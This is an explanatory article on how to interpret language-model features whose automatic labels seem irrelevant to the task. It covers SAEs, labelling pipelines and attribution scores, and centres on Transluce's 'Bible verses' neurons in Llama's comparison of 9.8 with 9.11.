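# Interpreting high-attribution features whose labels seem irrelevant to the task

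## What features, labels and attribution scores are

A language model computes its answers using many thousands of internal variables. Researchers have built tools that list the variables with the most influence on a particular answer, each with a short verbal label. Sometimes a variable near the top of the list has a label that seems irrelevant to the task, such as "Bible verses" when the model is deciding whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) provides labels for every neuron in one of Meta's Llama models and reports "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content. Interpreting such a result requires knowing where the variable, the label and the measure of influence each come from.

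### Features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, a vector, and it revises that vector in a series of steps called layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it, leaving out some details such as normalisation:

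next vector = current vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to all later layers, so a single early variable can affect many later computations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a number for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

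The simplest internal variable to study is the neuron, a single number inside an MLP. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose neurons Choi and colleagues labelled, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. A neuron's value on a given token is its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when this value is far from zero. Activations in this model can be positive or negative, so each neuron needed two labels, one for each sign. For example, one neuron has its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places around Puget Sound.

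Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) traced this to superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

If concepts lie along directions, and the directions do not line up with single neurons, then one can try to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an activation vector x becomes

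x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary, with length one. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of that direction on this input, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. Training penalises the size of the error and the total of the activations, which pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to exactly zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs whose dictionaries could hold 131,000 directions, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

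Marks and colleagues put the error in this equation at 1–15% of the variance in x for their SAEs, so a list of features can leave out part of what the model is computing. The dictionary is also not unique. Zhao points out that if two concepts always occur together in the training text, nothing in training leads the SAE to separate them. An SAE direction is a hypothesis about what the model's variables are, and it needs testing.

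The word feature covers both kinds of unit, the single neuron and the SAE direction.

### Labels

A feature initially has only an index number. Because there are hundreds of thousands of features to label, another language model nearly always writes the labels. The usual labeling pipeline has three steps.

1. Run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, its top-activating examples.
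2. Show these passages to a language model, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they share.
3. Score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activation on passages that the describing model has not seen.

Choi and colleagues drew their passages from a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text. They gave their describing model 10 to 20 passages at a time, and it produced 25 candidate descriptions per feature. They then gave another language model, the simulator, only a description and a passage, and it predicted how strongly the feature would fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations over 20 strongly activating passages and 5 random ones.

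Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron, an early version of the describing model offered "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. Another candidate, a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds to the letters "ab", so the first description would have misled a reader who saw nothing else. Over 100 neurons, the highest-scoring descriptions averaged 0.61, while those a human expert wrote from the same passages averaged 0.55. The automatic labels are therefore no worse than careful manual ones on this measure, but an average correlation of 0.61 is too low to treat them as definitions.

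In another pipeline, Paulo and colleagues showed their describing model 40 passages per feature, then tested whether a language model could use the resulting label to pick out the passages on which the feature fires. Labels based only on the strongest passages tended to be specific but miss the feature's weaker activations, while labels based on passages sampled evenly across the activation range could be too vague to be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from November 2026, combines the two methods, using up to ten top passages and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) generally found human labels more reliable than those from their automatic pipeline, and wrote most of theirs by hand.

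Readers usually see the result on a page like those of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a typical page has a label at the top, sometimes with a score out of 100, then the top-activating passages and the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. For example, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labelled one SAE feature in layer 21 of Llama-3.1-8B "references to biblical texts and verses". Labels are short partly because one of the site's labelling methods requires concise descriptions. That method also shows the model writing the label only 24 tokens around each activation peak.

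### Ablation and attribution scores

Ablation is the direct way to measure what a feature contributes to an answer. Researchers run the model on a prompt and record an output y, such as the log-probability of one answer minus that of another. Then they set the feature's activation to zero, run the rest of the model again and measure how much y changes. For an SAE feature, this means subtracting fᵢ(x)vᵢ from the activation vector and leaving everything else, including the error, unchanged. Mean ablation sets the activation to an average value instead, because a feature that is never zero on normal text may behave oddly when set to zero.

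*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing one SAE feature raises that probability to 0.403, so the feature's influence on the correct answer was negative.

Ablation needs a fresh run for every feature, which is too slow when a layer has tens of thousands. Most tools therefore estimate the result from a gradient. The gradient ∂y/∂a is the rate at which y changes when the feature's activation a changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the model yields it for every feature at once. The score is the product

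attribution score = a × ∂y/∂a

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) identifies this product as a first-order Taylor estimate with zero as the baseline. It estimates how much y changes as a goes from zero to its current value, assuming that y is a straight line in a with the slope measured at the current value.

Suppose the feature "Bible verses" has activation 2.0 on the decimals prompt, and the gradient is 0.3. The score is 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6, which predicts that setting the feature to zero, with everything before it unchanged, would lower y by about 0.6. If y is the log-probability of "9.8" minus that of "9.11" and starts at 1.0, it should drop to about 0.4. The odds in favour of the right answer would fall from roughly 2.7 to 1 to roughly 1.5 to 1.

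The score of 0.6 applies only to one prompt and one choice of y. It would be the same if the feature were firing weakly, at 0.2, with a steep gradient of 3.0. Choi and colleagues noticed that highly attributed neurons can indeed have activations outside the top range from which their labels came.

The straight-line assumption is often quite good. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues found that gradient predictions had the same sign as the real effect in 91–97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most SAE features, but too low in the earliest layers. The errors grow where y curves sharply as the activation changes, which is the subject of *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026).

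The baseline doesn't have to be zero. In attribution patching, researchers compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and ask which features account for the model's shift from "is" to "are". The difference between a feature's activations on the two prompts replaces a, and the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The same feature can score high against zero and low against a second prompt that also makes it fire, so a score means little unless the baseline is known.

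A gradient can also miss an influence altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function that rises in step with its input from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, and so is the gradient score, although moving the input back to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the whole path from the baseline a′ to the actual activations a:

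IGᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂aᵢ (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct answer of 1. In practice, researchers approximate the integral using a handful of points; Marks and colleagues used ten.

Any ranking of features by influence depends on the method used to score them. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all the variables add up to the total change in y between the baseline and the actual input. But an individual score can differ from the effect of ablating that variable. Suppose y is the smaller of two activations, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to the first activation and nothing to the second. Ablation gives each an effect of 1, because zeroing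 either one alone reduces y to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a third method that would split the credit in half, and concede that the choice between that split and their own is "somewhat subjective".

### Trigger, effect and relevance

The label and the score together suggest that the model used Bible verses to compare the decimals. That claim depends on the answers to three separate questions: what makes the feature fire, what its firing changes in the model's later computation and output, and whether the concept in the label should matter for this task.

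Most labels describe only what triggers a feature, because they are based only on passages that made it fire. The feature's effect on the model's output can be quite different. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model's output turned towards war. From both observations, they concluded that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither "business" nor "war" would be a good label by itself, and "war" would look absurd on a prompt about company finances.

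Even the half of the display that shows a feature's effects can be surprising. One SAE feature in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B most strongly promotes the tokens "verses" and "verse". Seven of the ten tokens it suppresses most are three-digit numbers, perhaps because verse numbers seldom run that high. The weights are small and cover only the direct path from the feature to the output, but a reader who knew only the word "verse" would be unlikely to guess that the feature had anything to do with numbers.

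Knowing more about what triggers a feature doesn't show how it affects the output, either. In the "Turkish" example, a statistical method that uses activations and outputs on ordinary prompts ranked a different feature first. Zeroing that feature barely changed the probability, although it altered the activation vector four times as much as zeroing the feature that did matter, which the method had ranked 23rd. Ordinary prompts only show how the output behaves for the activations they produce, and an ablation can move the activations in a direction those prompts don't cover. Guo and colleagues prove that in such cases, data from ordinary prompts determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect. Finding the effect requires intervening, or at least computing gradients.

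Measurements of the model cannot by themselves settle whether a feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues studied a profession classifier trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted the right answer. A gender feature in that classifier can have an accurate label and a real effect. It is objectionable because people have decided that gender should not determine the answer, so Marks and colleagues' method removes features that "a human judges to be task-irrelevant".

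That human judges mainly from the label and the passages behind it, as shown in the display. The score depends on neither. For an SAE feature, the gradient is the overlap between the direction vᵢ and the direction in which y rises fastest, so the score depends on fᵢ(x), vᵢ and the rest of the model. If the feature were renamed "numbers with a separator", its score would still be 0.6, but it would no longer seem strange.

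Ameisen and colleagues found a case where the right label depends on the prompt. They asked a model to complete the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and three of the features involved responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Digital technology is irrelevant to spelling an acronym, but the features mattered because the word begins with D. In another prompt, about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one of the features they grouped under his name fires more strongly on the word "synergy". If it were labelled "synergy", it would seem irrelevant to a question about basketball.

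So when a feature with a high score has a label that seems irrelevant, there are several candidate explanations:

- The label is poor, and describes the trigger wrongly or leaves out the effect.
- The feature is polysemantic, and the label names a concept other than the one at work on this prompt.
- The feature does a general job that many tasks share, and the label describes one conspicuous use of it.
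- The influence is real but spurious: the concept in the label does affect the answer, and it ought not to.
- The score is wrong, and the feature has little effect on the answer.

More than one of these can be true at once. For instance, a neuron that mixes several concepts will often have a poor label too, because the passages that activate it most strongly may all involve only one of those concepts.

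## Bible-verse neurons and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11

The Bible verses come from a real experiment with Monitor, an online tool released in October 2024 by Transluce, then a new non-profit research lab. Monitor displays the neurons behind an answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and lets the user strengthen or silence them. Its labels come from Choi and colleagues at the same lab. *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool and includes a case study of a mistake common among language models at the time, in which Llama answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8.

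### The Transluce experiment

Meng and colleagues began with a ranking of neurons by attribution score. Monitor's AI linter, which groups related labels, produced groups about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Each group relates to the digits. The attacks took place on 9/11, the acceleration due to gravity is about 9.8 metres per second squared, and 9:8 and 9:11 could refer to verses in chapter 9 of a book of the Bible.

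The next step was to silence neurons by concept. The user types a query such as "Bible verses", and the tool zeroes the 500 neurons whose labels match it best, or about 0.1% of the neurons in the model.

Correcting a single prompt would prove little, because a small disturbance can change an answer when the two options were nearly tied. Meng and colleagues therefore wrote 1,280 comparison questions, using two templates and putting the numbers in both orders. They also zeroed randomly chosen neurons to check whether the score depended on which neurons were zeroed.

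| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Randomly chosen | 54–57% |
| "Bible verses" | 76% |
| "Bible verses" combined with other suspect concepts | 77% or 79% (text and figure differ) |

Guessing would score 50%, so the intact model did barely better than chance. With 1,280 questions, the standard error on a score near 55% is about 1.4 percentage points. The random results all fall within the range expected from noise, but the Bible result, with about 270 more correct answers, falls outside it. That result would still stand out if the questions were really only 320 independent pairs, each appearing in four versions.

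So at least some of the 500 neurons did push the model towards the wrong answer. Zeroing measures the effect directly, which makes it hard to dismiss the finding entirely as a flaw in the attribution scores. But the experiment doesn't confirm the scores of particular neurons, because the ranking only suggested the concept, and the tool then chose the neurons by their labels. Some of the 500 may have been barely active on these questions, so that zeroing them had almost no effect, and other neurons with high scores may have been left out because their labels mentioned something else. A handful of neurons could account for most of the 21 points.

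Also removing the neurons for the other suspect concepts, such as September 11, gained only another one to three points. Either these neurons mattered little, or they contributed to the same error as the Bible neurons, so removing them helped little once the Bible neurons were gone. Testing each concept alone and then all of them together would help distinguish these possibilities.

### What the Bible neurons might have been doing

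Meng and colleagues offered several explanations for the result, the most intuitive being that the model treated the numbers as chapter and verse. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that ordered the numbers as Bible citations would wrongly conclude that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Dates work the same way, since September 11 comes after September 8. If this explanation is right, the "Bible verses" label is correct and the neurons' influence on the answer is spurious.

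Gravity explains the error less well. It could explain why 9.8 activates certain neurons, but it gives no ordering that places 9.11 above 9.8. The linter grouped neurons by what their labels had in common, so a group can appear near the top without explaining the answer.

Another possibility is that the Bible neurons matter only because they add noise, and not because verses have an order. The digits activate many concepts at once, and together these might interfere with the part of the model that compares the numbers. Removing neurons at random didn't help, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. It doesn't rule the idea out, because a random neuron may be much less active on these questions than a Bible neuron, so removing it would remove less noise. A fair comparison would need random neurons that are about as active on these questions as the Bible neurons.

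Work on a related task gives the distraction reading some indirect support. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly only 55% of the time, but a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's activations, identified the larger number 95% of the time. The model can evidently have enough information to compare two numbers and still answer almost at random. Yuchi and colleagues caution that their probes show what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. They also didn't look for distracting concepts, so the gap could have some other cause.

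The remaining explanation is that the neurons are polysemantic, and respond both to Bible verses and to something involved in comparing numbers. This would fit the "bible" neurons that Choi and colleagues saw firing on unrelated text, which they tentatively attributed to superposition. Neurons can serve several numerical tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that in one layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, almost all the neurons involved in calculations with cyclic concepts, such as hours, were among the 28 it had identified for addition.

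However, zeroing these neurons didn't lower the model's accuracy, so if they help it compare numbers, they must contribute to a method that fails on these questions. One candidate is a neuron that responds to two whole numbers with a separator between them, as in Bible citations, dates and software version numbers. If such a neuron fired most strongly on Bible citations, the labelling pipeline would very likely call it "Bible verses". It would then push 9.11 above 9.8 without the model having "thought of" the Bible in any meaningful sense. This is speculation, but it shows that the readings can overlap, since the model could be ordering the numbers like chapter and verse even though the label is too narrow.

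Meng and colleagues also reported that zeroing neurons related to "climbing" had no effect. This is a little surprising on the chapter-and-verse reading, because American rock-climbing grades also put 5.11 above 5.8. But those grades begin with a 5, so the climbing neurons may have played little part in questions about other numbers. The result at least shows that zeroing 500 neurons with a suggestive label isn't enough to raise the score.

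They also warned that the result might reflect overfitting, meaning that the chosen neurons might work on these questions but fail on others. With a searchable database of every neuron in the model, a user can try many concepts, and some will raise accuracy on a given set of questions for reasons that have little to do with their names. The usual protection is to choose the concept using one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

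A list of influential neurons will nearly always contain something strange, which makes it easy to find a story after the fact. Later work from Transluce suggests how selective the reader has to be. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same labels with a different attribution method and asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores, then picked out by hand 23 with "particularly meaningful descriptions". They left more than 90% of the high-scoring neurons out of the explanation, even though the model needed no correcting on this question.

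Arora and colleagues then ran a more specific test than the decimals experiment. When they suppressed the neurons grouped under "Texas", the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. The change matched the label. A rise in accuracy after suppressing "Bible verses" is less informative, because it would look the same whether the neurons had supplied a biblical ordering, noise or something else.

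### What the accuracy figure measures

In every question in the Transluce experiment, the larger number has one decimal digit, like 9.8, and the smaller has more, like 9.11. The percentage of correct answers is therefore also the percentage of times the model chose the number with fewer digits. Both points are inferences from the experiment's design, not among its findings.

Suppose that zeroing the neurons only made the model more likely to choose the shorter number, without improving its ability to compare decimals. Accuracy would still rise from 55% to 76%. On a second set, with pairs such as 9.2 and 9.85, where the longer number is larger, the same change in preference would lower accuracy from 45% to 24%. Accuracy over both sets would be 50% before and after. If the model had become better at comparing decimals, its accuracy should rise on both sets.

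Putting the numbers in both orders guards against a preference for whichever number comes first or second, but not against a preference for shorter numbers. Yuchi and colleagues found a preference for position in two of their models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which almost always chose the second number whatever its value.

The reported results also don't cover off-target tasks, so we can't tell whether suppressing the 500 neurons made the model worse at something else, such as answering questions about the Bible or handling dates. The intervention might have repaired the model, or it might have replaced one set of errors with another. This omission is understandable in a case study meant to demonstrate a debugging tool, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the result to justify suppressing "irrelevant" features.

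### Digits and whole numbers

A simpler explanation of the error, which doesn't involve Bible verses, is that the model compares the parts after the decimal point as whole numbers, and 11 is greater than 8. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an example of this reasoning in the output of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After stating that the whole-number parts are equal, the output reads, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8". A model's written reasoning may not describe its internal computation, but this rule does produce the error.

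The way models split text into tokens may encourage the error. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that 9.11 often becomes the three tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". It attributes the error to a comparison of the final tokens. The token "11" doesn't itself indicate that its first digit stands for tenths, so the model has to infer that from the decimal point before it.

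Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked at what happens to numbers inside the model. They suspected that models store the separate digits of a number more precisely than its overall value. To test this, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B whole numbers up to 2,000 and trained probes to recover each digit from the activations. Their probes placed the ten digits around a circle, with digit t at the point

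(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so that 9 is next to 0. On numbers held out from training, the probes recovered all the digits correctly about 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around one circle identified the right number less than 1% of the time.

They then altered the digits inside Llama. In a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the part of the activation vector that encoded the tens digit, which should move the digit halfway around the circle, from 7 to 2. If the model relied entirely on this encoding, it would answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on which digit they changed, and came close in about half. A comparable edit based on the number's overall value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit encodings evidently affect the answer,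 but the modest success rate means the model may also use other representations, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

The errors also suggest that Llama was not comparing approximate values. When two numbers differed in only one digit, it chose the wrong one in 6% of cases if the difference was in the units, 3% if it was in the tens and 8% if it was in the hundreds. A model that compared approximate values should confuse 121 with 171 much less often than with 122, and should hardly ever make a mistake when the hundreds differ.

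Storing numbers digit by digit is not enough to cause the decimal error. A model that lined up the digits at the decimal point would compare 8 tenths with 1 tenth and get the right answer. It would make the mistake if it lined up "8" and "11" as whole numbers, so that 11 had a digit in the tens place and 8 had none. Levy and Geva's result makes this alignment error plausible but doesn't show that it occurs, because they studied only whole numbers and left fractions to later work.

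The whole-number rule and the chapter-and-verse reading predict the same answer to every question in the Transluce set, so accuracy on that set can't show whether a model is treating decimals as Bible citations or just comparing 11 with 8.

### Prompt format and layer-10 attention

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, traced the same mistake in the same model to a different cause, the format of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly every time when "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" was followed only by "Answer:", but incorrectly every time when the question had "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. Llama's official chat template also produced the error, though Sandoval reports the rate as 95% in one place and 100% in another.

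Sandoval then copied activations from a successful run into a failing one, a technique called activation patching. Copying everything from a layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 produced the correct answer, while doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not. He also reports that patching in the opposite direction introduced the mistake.

Each layer's attention is split into 32 units called heads. Sandoval reports that copying any eight even-numbered heads in layer 10 repaired the answer, but copying only seven never did, and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked.

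This account and the Transluce one could both be true. Attention in layer 10 changes the vector that all later neurons receive, so the prompt format might determine whether the Bible neurons fire. If so, zeroing those neurons and repairing the attention would interrupt the same process at different points. The Transluce accuracy on each of its two templates would also matter, because an average of 55% could come from one format that nearly always works and another that usually fails.

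The details of Sandoval's study are hard to rely on, however. He set the model to choose its most probable token at every step, so repeating one prompt 1,000 times should give the same answer each time. The repetitions therefore add almost no evidence, and the narrow confidence intervals he calculates from them have little meaning. He says he tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, which would require about 6.5 million runs, but he gives the total only as more than 3,000. In a comparison with other models, he reports error rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. An appendix even lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the format that works.

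His test of other number pairs is more informative, though it doesn't support his summary of it.

| Pair | "Answer:" format | Q&A format | Layer-10 repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Works |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Fails |

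Sandoval writes that the repair succeeds whenever the error occurs, and counts this as 80% of the pairs. But in his results, only two of the five pairs fail in the Q&A format, and the repair works on one of them. One success is very little evidence for a general mechanism of numerical comparison, and the effect may be specific to that pair of numbers.

The model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly, although both the chapter-and-verse reading and the whole-number rule predict a mistake, since verse 8:12 comes after verse 8:7 and 12 is greater than 7. The association of 9.11 with the September 11 attacks might explain the failure on that number, but not the failure on 10.11. More likely, several influences compete and their balance differs from pair to pair. The Transluce baseline of 55% fits this better than any rule the model always follows, because a model that consistently used the whole-number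 rule on those questions would have scored close to zero.

In all five of Sandoval's pairs, as in the Transluce experiment, the number with one decimal digit is the larger. In both studies, a change that made the model favour shorter numbers would therefore look like a repair of its arithmetic.

Sandoval also tried to correct the error by changing individual neurons, which he looked for using Monitor's code. He selected eight in layers 7 to 15 that were more active in the failing format and shifted their activations towards their values in the successful format. This never fixed the answer. He concluded that the neurons causing the mistake are the same ones the model needs for correct decimal processing. But most of the eight had nearly the same activations in both formats, so the shifts were tiny, and they could equally have failed because these neurons have little to do with the error.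 His result also doesn't contradict the Transluce result, which involved setting 500 neurons, chosen by label, to zero.

### Similar cases and later models

A reader of Transluce's launch letter described a very similar fix for letter counting, another well-known weakness. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r. Monitor showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed them, the model correctly answered two. This is only one prompt, however, with no test of other words and no comparison with suppressing random neurons.

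The decimal error occurs mainly in an earlier generation of models. The 2026 survey still calls it one of the most pervasive failures of its kind, but the cases above involve small models from 2024. Even among small models, performance depends heavily on the exact task. Yuchi and colleagues report 100% accuracy when both numbers are in the same notation. On their mixed-notation test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55% and OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 scored 94%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised the Llama model's score to 96%, without anyone identifying or removing a distracting concept.

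## How a label can miss what a feature does

A label such as "Bible verses" can go wrong at any step of the labelling pipeline, whether in the choice of passages, the summary or the score. Readers can't tell from the label which step failed. Even an accurate label usually describes only what activates the feature, but a reader of an attribution list also needs to know what effect the feature has.

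### The choice of passages

A neuron's apparent meaning can depend heavily on the text researchers use to interpret it, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They fed BERT, an early language model from Google, about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of online novels. For each neuron they examined in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

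On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most opened with dates, such as "On 16 June 2006". In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Someone who looked at only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron confidently, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

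To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set came from a neuron. Both saw one in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, which have no special role in the model, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

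Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a subject. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so a different group of neighbours ranks highest in each. Annotators' readiness to see patterns probably adds to the effect, since the number of patterns they reported per set ranged from about 0.6 to 1.6 across annotators.

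Some patterns did hold across all four text collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Chance alone would produce this pattern for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs in one collection. It appeared for 23–30% of pairs in single collections and for 1.9% in all four at once, far more than chance would produce in all four. Some neurons therefore do track something that holds across kinds of text, but a pattern in one collection is weak evidence that a neuron does so.

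The experiment used whole sentences and one older model, so its percentages may not apply to features in a model like Llama. But any label drawn from top-activating passages carries the same risk. For instance, the hypothetical neuron for two numbers with a separator might be labeled "Bible verses" if the corpus has a lot of scripture, but "software versions" if it has a lot of technical documentation.

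### How well labels predict firing

Top-activating passages are also a poor test of a label, because they can't reveal text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels that OpenAI researchers had produced by using GPT-4 to describe 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 labels with a correlation score of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%. They took each label to mean that the neuron fires on words that fit the label and on no others, and they tested both parts of that claim.

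The neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the words on which the neurons fired. For example, a neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. The labels did contain some information, since labels paired with random neurons predicted nothing. But the 50% matters more to someone reading an attribution list, because the feature has already fired and the reader needs to know whether the label covers the reason.

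Labels with such high scores can be this inaccurate because the scoring used only ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a fraction n of all passages contain it, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the faulty label has about a 99.5% chance of a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. That correlation is weak evidence, because every label in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within so narrow a range tend to be weak. The argument about random passages applies more generally. Choi and colleagues also used just five random passages when scoring their Llama labels, so their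 score should be similarly insensitive to labels that are too broad.

It can also be unclear what a label predicts. One of OpenAI's labels reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". "Bible verses" could also mean either the text of the verses or the notation for citing them, and only the notation has any obvious connection with 9.8 and 9.11. Huang and colleagues suggest that a more formal language might work better than English. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) takes up this idea with labels in a structured language.

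### What the describing model overlooks

A describing model can also miss what a feature's passages share, even when the passages are good. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps human experts find such failures and applied it to the 16,384 features of an SAE on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models each labelled every feature, and three experts then independently assigned each feature to one of five categories.

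| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The labels capture the pattern in the passages | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Missed Syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed Context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Noisy Activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
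| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A neuron labeled "Bible verses" that actually responds to the arrangement of digits and punctuation in a citation would fall under the category "Missed Syntax". One of the experts found surface patterns easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

The percentages are rough because the experts gave a final category to only 88, 85 and 106 features respectively by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgments to the rest. The figures for the two "Missed" categories are based on between two and six hand-labelled features per expert, so a disagreement as large as 0.4% against 7.2% isn't surprising. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had judged at greater length with help from an AI model. On a scale where 1 is perfect and every category counts equally,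 the hand-made judgments scored 0.60–0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29. The check overrepresents difficult cases, but the scores are still too low to conclude much from the split between syntax and context. The broader finding that almost half the features had no visible pattern is more reliable because all three experts reached it.

Filtering labels by score can let noisy features through. When the researchers replaced the experts with simple cutoffs on automatic scores, the cutoffs identified only 10% of the noisy features in the check and classified 58% of them as well explained. A feature can therefore have a respectable score and a fluent label even though a careful reader would find no pattern in its passages.

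"No visible pattern" may still be too harsh a description of some of these features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features, and features best described by their outputs, might deserve a category of their own. A feature with unrelated triggers but a consistent effect on the output would look noisy to an expert who saw only the triggers.

Seeing a label early can also mislead experts. One read the summary "missing" for a feature before looking at its passages, found few that matched the idea, and rejected the label. On a second look, the expert found the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two other decisions in this way. The two experts who read the passages first didn't have this problem. Anyone puzzled by a "Bible verses" feature could try covering the label and reading the passages first.

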